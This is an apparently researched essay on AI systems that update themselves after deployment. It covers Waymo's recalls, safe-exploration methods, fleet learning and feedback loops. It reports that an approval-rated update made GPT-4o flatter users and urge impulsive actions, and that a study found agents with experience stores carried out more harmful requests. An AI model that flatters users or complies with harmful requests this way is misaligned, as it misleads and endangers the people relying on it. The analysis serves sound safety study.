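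The June remedy addressed both faults by improving recognition of construction zones and ranking them above other freeway hazards. It also makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm when recognition is uncertain. Outside the driving software, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more if a car enters one.

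Accounts of when the cars returned to freeways differ because some date the resumption of operations and others the return of public rides. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway "operations" on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. A day later, SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days. Between 25 June and 29 July, the cars presumably used freeways without paying passengers.

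The next closed-lane events that Waymo lists began on 1 October. The two months without a listed event were weak evidence of improvement. Before the May pause, the filing lists such events on three days in about six months of public service, an average of one every two months. At that rate, the chance of a two-month gap would be about e^(−1), or 37%, even if nothing had improved.

According to Rivers, the filing for recall 26E086 lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, dates the two incidents cited by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and on 6 November another tried to get past highway patrol cars that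 were holding back traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but the news came out only on 17 November. The company still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May events. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

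The two incidents point to different gaps. The June remedy fell short for the three cars on 5 November, which entered the kind of place it was meant to keep them out of. In the traffic break, a patrol car was weaving across an open freeway. The June software improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but, as Waymo describes it, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and an open freeway doesn't meet that condition. Waymo called the problem "construction zones" in June and "closed freeway lanes" in November, which suggests that the company now also sees a wider category.

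These failures also cluster, with 15 of the 24 events in the two freeway recalls happening on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers misread a closure for their own separate reasons. A fault in a fleet is therefore more dangerous than one would expect from its average rate. But when the first car enters a closed lane, the company can keep the cars behind it out if someone notices and closes the lane on the fleet's maps within minutes.

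### Whether to keep driving in the meantime

Waymo kept its cars on the road around school buses while it worked on the fault. The Austin district asked it to stop operating on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. That is a low standard, since Austin's cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

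Waymo also points to its crash record, estimating that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 and that its rate of serious-injury crashes is more than 90% lower than that of human drivers. Two independent analyses cited by NPR support the claim that the cars are safer. Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate in Phoenix 76% lower than that of human drivers, though the institute cautions that differences in reporting make such comparisons difficult. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per mile fell, according to federal data.

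In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo should have placed stopped school buses outside its operational design domain. Its cars would then avoid them as far as possible, and shut down safely if they met one, until Waymo could prove to school districts that it had completely solved the problem. He suggests that the cars could keep away from known bus routes and stops when buses are running, which would disrupt service less than suspending it for the district's eight hours a day.

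The crash record doesn't refute this argument, because an average over all driving can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose encounters with loading school buses account for 0.01% of a fleet's total risk. A fault that made those encounters ten times as dangerous would raise the total by only 0.09%. Crash statistics also leave out cars that enter a construction zone and hit nothing. At the time of the June recall, the federal data for Phoenix included four Waymo incidents on or near freeways and none in a construction zone, although the recall lists six cases of cars entering construction zones there.

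Koopman's standard carries risks too. If Waymo withdraws, some of its passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. Nobody expects those drivers to have "completely solved" the problem. This is mainly an argument against taking the cars off the road for hours at a time, but it is much weaker against routing them around scheduled bus stops. Waymo had accepted limits of that kind for floods on the day of the first event.

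### What the filings leave out

A recall filing lists failures, but to calculate a failure rate, an outsider also needs the number of encounters that the cars handled correctly. If Waymo's cars in Austin had met 2,000 loading buses by mid-January, 24 violations would be a rate of 1.2%, and if they had met 200,000, it would be 0.012%. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the public may never see the answer. In a related investigation, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone, and the space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

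The filings also don't describe how the cars learned. Waymo writes of "software updates" and "enhancements", which could mean a retrained network, a changed penalty or a new line of code. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Waymo replayed old examples to prevent forgetting, or whether correcting one situation made the cars worse in another. The recalls are good evidence of how long a correction takes and how it can fall short, but not of which training method works best.

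Outsiders also usually cannot tell whether a fix failed or the category was wider than the engineers thought. A car that passes a school bus after the November update might have ranked two situations wrongly again, or it might never have recognised that the bus was loading. Video from the bus would look the same in either case. NHTSA asked Waymo for recordings of what each car perceived and predicted and which path it planned, which could show which error occurred.

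## Letting the running system update itself

Waymo took 56 days from the first known case to correct how its fleet behaved around school buses. A system that learns in operation could in principle correct a mistake within minutes, but it would use the correction before anyone had tested it.

### Learning from the results of actions

A system that learns from its own actions repeatedly predicts what an action will do, takes the action, compares the result with the prediction, and adjusts its world model or its policy.

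Suppose a warehouse robot's world model assumes that the brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second. From 2 metres per second, the robot should then stop within 1 metre. One morning it needs 1.25 metres, which corresponds to a braking rate of only 1.6. The robot moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the new figure:

new estimate = 2 + 0.25 × (1.6 − 2) = 1.9

If the brakes stay at 1.6, the estimate falls to about 1.62 after ten stops. A larger step would move the estimate faster, but a single stop on a dusty floor would then change it too much.

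A system can also adjust its policy directly. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, learns this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its *reward*, the number that training tries to raise. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

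0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely, so developers don't have to write a rule for when to show nothing.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, contrast learning from action with learning from observation, which works well with large datasets but is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. For example, recordings might show that slow robots break more crates, because staff slow them down for fragile loads. A robot that varied its own speed with the same load would find that slowness wasn't the cause. However, learning from action can take a great many trials, even for simple tasks. A world model reduces the number by letting the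 system predict the results of actions before trying them.

### The exploration problem

A system learns most from a trial when it knows least about the outcome. Suppose a robot estimates a route's failure rate with a standard formula, (failures + 1) ÷ (trips + 2). If it has failed on 10 of 1,000 trips, one more failure raises the estimate from 1.1% to 1.2%. If it has never tried the route, a single failure raises the estimate from 50% to 67%.

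Researchers often reward a system for exploring. Dupoux and colleagues list prediction error, uncertainty and novelty among the signals that encourage exploration. These signals draw the system towards situations that its world model handles badly, where it probably also estimates danger poorly. A system can restart a video game after a mistake, but a robot that tests its grip at the top of a staircase may not get another try.

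Small risks also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 robots each make 1,000 choices a day and pick at random 1% of the time, they make 10,000 random choices a day. If one in 1,000 of those damages something, the fleet has ten accidents a day.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue for learning after deployment in *Position*, but they point out that a common way of scoring it, long-run average reward, hides this problem. That score is meaningful only if a system can recover from wherever it ends up, and many real systems can fail irreversibly.

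A system can ask a person before it tries something new, if someone who knows the answer is available. Engineers can also limit what it may try, what it may do and when it may change its policy.

### Widening a safe set

One way to limit exploration is to start from a small set of states that engineers have shown to be safe, and let the system extend it:

1. Engineers supply the starting set, a way to measure the safety margin, and the smallest acceptable margin.
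2. The system acts within the set and measures its margin.
3. From an assumed limit on how fast the margin can change, it calculates the lowest margin it could have in nearby untried states.
4. It adds a state if even that lowest margin is acceptable and it can get back from there.
5. It repeats this until it can add no more states.

Suppose a robot is learning how fast it can take a corner. It swings wider at higher speeds and must stay at least 20 cm from the shelves. Its measurements are accurate to within 5 cm, and the engineers assume that each extra metre per second costs at most 50 cm of clearance. After each trial:

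next speed = speed tried + (lowest plausible clearance − 20) ÷ 50

| Speed tried (m/s) | Clearance measured (cm) | Lowest plausible clearance (cm) | Next speed allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 55 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 45 | 40 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 | 30 | 25 | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 25 | 20 | 2.2 |

If clearance falls by no more than 50 cm for each extra metre per second, the robot can more than double its speed without a trial that could bring it too close to the shelves. On a wet patch, clearance might fall much faster, and the calculation would allow a speed that makes the robot hit the shelves. Engineers can assume a higher figure, but then the robot increases its speed in smaller steps and learns more slowly.

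The robot must be able to return because a state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave, like the bottom of a ramp that the robot can't climb. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 work on safe exploration centers on this ability to return. The method can miss good options. If a legged robot is stable at a slow walk and at a trot but stumbles at speeds in between, it will never discover the trot, because it would have to pass through unsafe speeds to reach it.

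### A separate check on each action

Engineers can place a second program between the policy and the motors. Alshiekh and colleagues described such a program for reinforcement learning in 2018 and called it a *shield*. The engineers write a safety rule and a simple model of how the system moves. They use these to work out which states leave at least one safe action open, whatever happens next. During operation, the shield lets an action through only if it leads to such a state, and otherwise substitutes a safe action.

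Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second with a crate 2.5 metres ahead, and it makes a decision every half second. The shield allows an action if:

distance covered before the next decision + stopping distance afterwards ≤ gap

The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so holding the current speed needs 1 + 1 = 2 metres, and the shield allows it. Speeding up to 2.5 metres per second would need about 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.7 metres, so the shield makes the robot hold its speed. Half a second later the gap is 1.5 metres. Holding speed would still need 2 metres, so the robot has to brake.

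This limit suits a changing policy particularly well, because the check doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Engineers can test the shield once and leave it alone while the policy changes every hour. But the shield has its own world model, which can become outdated. If the brakes had weakened to 1.6, the robot would still stop in time, but at 1.2 it would need about 2.7 metres and hit the crate. A cautious design would let new measurements make the shield stricter automatically, but require a person's approval to relax it.

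A shield also can't enforce a rule about something the system fails to recognise, such as a school bus that is loading. When the shield replaces an action the system proposed, the system must record the replacement as the action taken. Otherwise it may learn to associate the replacement's good result with its own dangerous proposal.

### Changing the policy only on strong evidence

Under the third limit, the system keeps its current policy while it tests a candidate, and switches only if the test data show, with a stated level of confidence, that the candidate is no worse. The test data must be separate from the data used to train the candidate, since a policy tends to look better on its own training data.

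Suppose the current policy succeeds in 95% of tasks. A simple lower limit for the candidate, at 95% confidence, is:

measured rate − 1.645 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) ÷ number of trials)

If the candidate succeeds in 97 of 100 trials, the lower limit is 94.2%, so the system keeps the old policy and collects more data. With 388 successes in 400 trials, the measured rate is the same, but the lower limit rises to 95.6%, so the system can switch.

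Those trials have to happen somewhere, such as in simulation or on a few supervised robots. The system can also estimate the candidate's results from the old policy's records, by giving each recorded action a weight:

weight = candidate's chance of taking the action ÷ old policy's chance of taking it

Reweighting the old policy's records to evaluate a candidate policy works badly when the two differ greatly. If the old policy took a shortcut on 1% of trips and the candidate would take it on half of them, each recorded shortcut counts 50 times, so a few lucky trips can determine the result. If the old policy never took the shortcut, the records contain no evidence about it.

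Frequent updates weaken the guarantee. At 95% confidence, a system that tests one candidate a day could accept up to 18 bad ones a year by chance, so it needs a stricter standard for each candidate. If the test tolerates a loss of half a point, 20 updates can add up to a loss of 10 points unless the system also compares each candidate with the original version. Detecting rare accidents requires a separate, much larger test, because a few hundred trials can't reveal them.

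### Robots that improve through work

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improved robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The robots attempted the tasks, people marked each attempt as a success or failure, and operators sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained until success, which let the researchers judge individual actions within a long attempt. If the estimate is 100 steps, and 50 steps later it is only 30, the actions in between saved 20 steps. The researchers labelled such actions positive and less helpful ones negative, trained the policy on both with their labels, and then ran it with the positive label as an input.

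On the espresso task and a varied laundry task, the robots more than doubled the number of jobs they completed per hour and made about half as many failed attempts. One model made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, the researchers used two rounds of 600 attempts to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and reached a 97% success rate.

This was release learning, and each round of retraining started from the original pretrained model because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent drift. In box assembly, the robots completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, and the rate doubled only after the second. A system that adopted every update automatically would have used the slower version, so it can be useful to have a person decide between rounds whether to adopt an update. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore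 little and rely on some randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

Physical Intelligence now offers a similar process to other companies. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload data, start the retraining on Physical Intelligence's computers and connect their robots to the resulting model. Weave, which makes laundry robots, reports on Physical Intelligence's website that adding Weave's data to the model's initial training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Both methods are also forms of release learning.

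AGIBOT's method comes closer to learning in operation. Sixteen robots restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. People supervised them and intervened when necessary. A central computer trained the robots' shared policy throughout and sent them the latest version every 50 training steps, without testing it first. The training updated only the part of the policy that produces movements and left the part that interprets images and language unchanged. The average score across eight tasks reached 0.95. On the four long tasks it was 0.91, up from 0.79 before the robots began learning at work.

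*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that needs less help from people once its robots have learned the basics from experts. Operators only mark attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the end and searches for similar moments in successful attempts, which may come from other robots. It typically keeps the ten closest matches and trains the policy more heavily on what the successful robots did next.

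The researchers tested the results on two robots that had contributed no data, with 120 trials per task:

| Task | Robots in the largest fleet | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 25 | 2 |

The improvement in flower arranging could easily be chance, but the other improvements are large. The final policies also succeeded more often than people operating the robots remotely. But two failures in 120 trials could still reflect a true failure rate of nearly 6%, which would be far too high for a task that could injure someone.

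The fleet updated its policy while it worked, so this counts as learning in operation, though on set tasks with operators present.

### Software that learns from its users

Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its training method needs data from the current version of the model, because data from an older version doesn't show how the current one behaves. The company therefore releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

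The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 28%.

Jackson and colleagues compared groups of people using Composer, the company's larger coding model, and found that the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both products rely on fast releases, since the copy that serves a user doesn't change its own weights. Tab is closer to a system that updates itself, because its developers don't describe testing each version before release, whereas the company does describe such testing for Composer.

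Lyft is a clearer case of learning in operation. Behdin and colleagues report that in 2021 the company deployed a system that matches drivers with passengers and updates itself from the results. Such a system estimates the value of having a free driver in a particular place, and corrects the estimate after each match. For example, if it estimates that a free driver is worth $20 at the airport, and a $12 trip takes the driver to an area where it estimates a free driver is worth $15, the match was worth $27, so the airport estimate should rise.

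To test the system, Lyft switched whole markets back and forth between the old and new methods. Splitting passengers evenly between the two methods at the same time would have skewed the comparison, because both groups would have drawn on the same drivers. The new system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

In all of these cases, a typical mistake does little harm. A programmer ignores a suggestion, a robot drops a phone, or a passenger waits longer. These cases are good evidence that fast learning from use can work, but they provide little evidence about jobs in which a single mistake can kill someone.

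### The argument for learning in operation

The argument has four premises:

- The world in which a deployed system works keeps changing.
- A frozen system therefore gets worse at its job.
- New releases come too late to prevent the loss.
- Engineers can make self-updates safe enough.

Behdin and colleagues defend a version of self-updating for systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment and can't realistically find a perfect policy. They exclude cases like draughts, where a program has already solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

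They identify four sources of change. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when Lyft's matches move drivers around a city. Conditions also change on their own, people revise the system's goals, and situations arise that training never covered. Dupoux and colleagues likewise argue that a larger training set can't remove the mismatch, because real life keeps producing unseen cases. They say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and see recent methods for adapting models during use as minor variations on a rigid design.

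Few people would dispute that the world changes, but a system doesn't always have to change with it. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, through very large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. A sufficiently broad model might handle most changes without new training. Behdin and colleagues reply that broad training gives a system a better start but can't cover everything it will meet over a long deployment. Even a factory arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate as it wears.

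A system that is frozen, or has nearly stopped learning, can fall behind when conditions change. Suppose a quantity has been 10 in each of 1,000 measurements and then changes to 20. After 100 more measurements, the average of all the data is only 10.9, while an estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement is almost exactly 20. In a simulation by Behdin and colleagues, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts, and a frozen policy eventually fails while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They designed the simulation to include this problem, so it shows that degradation can happen but not how common it is.

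Learning can also make a system worse, as it did with the two driving planners that Li and colleagues updated. Deciding whether to let a system update itself therefore means comparing how fast it would decline if frozen with how much damage imperfect updates would do. The result will differ from job to job.

### Whether releases come too late

If performance declines steadily between releases and each release restores it, then:

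average loss = rate of decline × time between releases ÷ 2

A system that loses one percentage point a month has an average loss of 0.5 points with monthly releases and 0.0035 points with a release every five hours. Releasing even more often would gain almost nothing.

This weakens the third premise. Behdin and colleagues present Cursor Tab as a success for continual learning, although the company trains and releases each version. They accept that automatic retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly to people deciding when and how it happens. But if releases every few hours provide most of the benefit, their evidence supports more frequent releases at least as much as self-updating.

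A new release comes too late when conditions change within seconds, as when a car reaches ice or a robot's motor fails. A robot in space may also be out of contact when it needs to adapt. In such cases the system often needs to correct only a few quantities in its world model, such as braking strength, and engineers can set a permitted range for each. Updates limited in this way are much easier to test than a policy that can change in any way.

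Waymo's 56 days are weaker support for self-updating than they appear. Passing a loading bus saves time and usually causes no collision, so a car that learned from collisions and journey times would not have learned to stop doing it. A reward that ignores the law isn't a trustworthy signal by the standard of Behdin and colleagues, so their argument wouldn't apply to that car.

### Whether tests still describe the system

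The main objection to the fourth premise is that every self-update can make the earlier safety tests out of date.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either degrades or needs people to intervene. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that takes over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. But a slow decline is usually easier to manage than a sudden change. A company that knows its cars are getting worse in some conditions can stop using them there, but it may learn of a bad self-update only through an accident. According to Behdin and colleagues, even Lyft's engineers acknowledged that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

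A stronger reply is to keep some parts of the system fixed. The shield and the rule for accepting updates both keep their tested behaviour while the policy behind the shield changes. Dupoux and colleagues propose something similar for more ambitious systems, in which a fixed controller that people could audit and constrain would decide when to learn, from what and by which method. They have not built such a system, and they acknowledge that greater adaptability makes a system harder to control. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

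Fixed parts protect only what engineers could specify in advance. A shield can guarantee that a delivery robot stops before it hits a crate, but not that the robot will still be polite to customers after a month of learning, unless someone has turned politeness into a rule.

### Copies that diverge

Robots that start with the same policy will diverge if each one learns on its own. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each update once a day can have 1,000 different policies after one day. If one of them injures someone, engineers can't assume they know whether the others have the same fault, and a repair that works on one robot may fail on another.

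The usual response is to pool the robots' experience and train one shared policy, as AGIBOT does. Pooling also speeds up learning, since a single robot would have needed 60 hours to collect what the fleet collected in four. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots may still run different versions of the policy during training because they finish their attempts at different times, so each robot needs to record which version it was using.

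Sharing a policy also spreads mistakes. A shared update can give every robot the same fault within minutes, whereas a fault that one robot learns by itself stays with that robot. A company can reduce both problems by sharing the policy, sending each update to a few robots first, and letting each robot adjust only a few physical quantities, such as its braking strength.

### Rules built on fixed models

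Much of AI governance also assumes that a model stays fixed after training. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe how developers and regulators focus on what a model can do when its training ends. A model that keeps learning after its release could become unsafe if someone feeds it harmful data or if new learning erases part of its safety training.

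Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring models after deployment, and say that much will depend on how companies implement continual learning. They also describe forms of governance that don't depend on a fixed model, such as rules for the model's provider or for the cloud services that run it. A regulator could, for example, hold a company responsible for how it controls updates, whichever weights are running. But monitoring finds a harmful change only after the system has started to use it, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be fatal.

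Behdin and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps learning might adapt to a new law without retraining from scratch. That could save time, but the system learns only from the signals it receives, so someone would still have to translate the law into a reward or a rule and then show that the changed system obeys it.

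## How experience can teach the wrong lesson

A system can learn just as its designers intended and still get worse, because experience can mislead. It may have only part of the evidence or a poor measure of success. It may also learn a harmful habit from harmless work, or rely on a false record.

### One-sided evidence

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut through a loading yard. The shortcut saves 5 minutes on 80% of trips and adds 5 minutes on the other 20%, when a lorry is in the way, so it saves 3 minutes on average. The robot takes the shortcut until the average saving on its own trips turns negative, and then never takes it again.

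A robot stops using the shortcut immediately if its first trip goes badly, and others stop later after a run of bad luck. By a standard formula for random walks, the chance that a robot's average ever turns negative is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. If 1,000 robots learn separately, about 250 will abandon a good shortcut and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Robots that wrongly start out using a bad shortcut do collect that evidence. If the shortcut fails on 80% of trips, every robot eventually abandons it, after an average of 1.7 trips.

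Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that any process that repeats its successes is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. They called this bias the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an option whose true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learners' final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. If the first two trials average +1, the expected final estimate is about +0.17, because ten more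 trials dilute the early luck, but if they average −1, it is about −0.67.

The bias fades as trials accumulate, but until then better statistics don't fully remove it. Denrell proved that learners who use Bayes' rule to allow for small samples are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic.

One remedy is to learn more slowly. If each robot has to make ten trips before it may give up, the share that abandon the good shortcut falls from 25% to about 1.5%. However, a robot with a bad shortcut then loses about 30 minutes before it stops, instead of 5. Denrell and March point out that a learner slow to reject good options is also slow to reject bad ones. That is acceptable when the robot loses only a few minutes, but a robot that has fallen down a staircase shouldn't keep trying staircases to get a balanced sample. Pooling experience is often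 better. If 1,000 robots make one trip each and share the results, their combined estimate will probably be within 15 seconds of the true average.

A system's choices can also produce too much evidence for what it already predicts. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version with one officer and two areas. Each day, the chance that the officer goes to an area equals that area's share of the recorded crimes, and any crime the officer finds goes into the record.

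Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another. A proportionate split would send the officer to the second area 52% of the time, but the system ends up sending the officer there every day. Each visit to the second area adds slightly more records on average, and more records lead to more visits. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a value that depends on luck and the system's initial records, so the system never learns that the rates are equal.

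In a simulation using estimated drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, the system sent all patrols to one district, although its proportionate share was 57%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues corrected it by discarding a larger share of the crimes that patrols found in the area they visited more often. If an officer goes to one area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and only 10% of those found in the other area. With this correction, the simulated system approached the true crime rates. The correction assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is, which the researchers doubt holds in practice.

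Older methods can create loops too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with *hot spots policing*, which uses simpler statistics to find areas with high crime. Over that period, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies had found elsewhere. An earlier field trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. As Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use, so it can't rule out a loop.

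A robotaxi company can create a similar loop when it collects training data. Suppose its cars upload a recording whenever they recognise a construction zone. The company then gets many examples of the zones its cars already recognise and few of those they miss. Giving less weight to frequently sampled cases helps but can't make up for cases the cars never upload, so the company also needs recordings chosen at random.

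### A flawed success signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

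An invented example shows how that can happen. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

| Weight on approval | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on approval passes about 46%, and then it favours flattery. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly can pass when tested separately but together make training favour flattery.

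The combined update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in them. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

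OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Sycophancy has fallen since then. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the main model in August 2025. On a test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports improvements found by outside researchers. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less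 likely to reinforce possible delusions. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. At least 13 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o harmed people, but they concern the model in general, which stayed in service long after the April update was gone.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The model's scores also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a test of health questions and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental-health test. Since the update changed both length and tone, these results don't show that less flattery caused the increase in errors.

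The underlying problem with approval ratings remains. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of 11 models from several companies. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than other people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

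That finding also casts doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. Measuring it helps when people eventually discover that the advice was bad, but someone who becomes more confident in a mistake may stay satisfied with it for years. A better safeguard is to judge updates by something that flattery can't improve, such as whether an expert finds the answer correct, and to keep that measure out of the training reward.

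### Unsafe habits from harmless tasks

An agent with an experience store can become less safe even if every task it learns from is harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with seven language models. The agents gathered experience from ordinary web tasks, such as shopping and using forums, or from simulated household chores. Only the store changed, not the models' weights.

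The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many they carried out. The table compares agents without stored experience to the same agents with a store built in advance from harmless tasks:

| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Broader web safety test | Household hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 57% → 64% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 35% → 38% | 30% → 39% |
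| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 40% → 43% | 25% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 46% → 51% | 25% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 52% → 54% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56% → 58% | 20% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 57% → 58% | 16% → 21% |

Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially on the browser test, which has only 100 tasks. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which chance can't plausibly explain. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

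When the agents added to their stores as they worked, unsafe behaviour rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, as Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, its share of unsafe responses rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. This is weaker evidence than the table, because it comes from one model and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

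Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the lessons, which record how agents completed tasks and include little about when to refuse. In one example, an agent receives an instruction to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The store supplies lessons from earlier tasks, such as focusing on the objects the task requires and finding a lamp before trying to switch it on. These lessons are sensible, but they all encourage the agent to proceed with the task.

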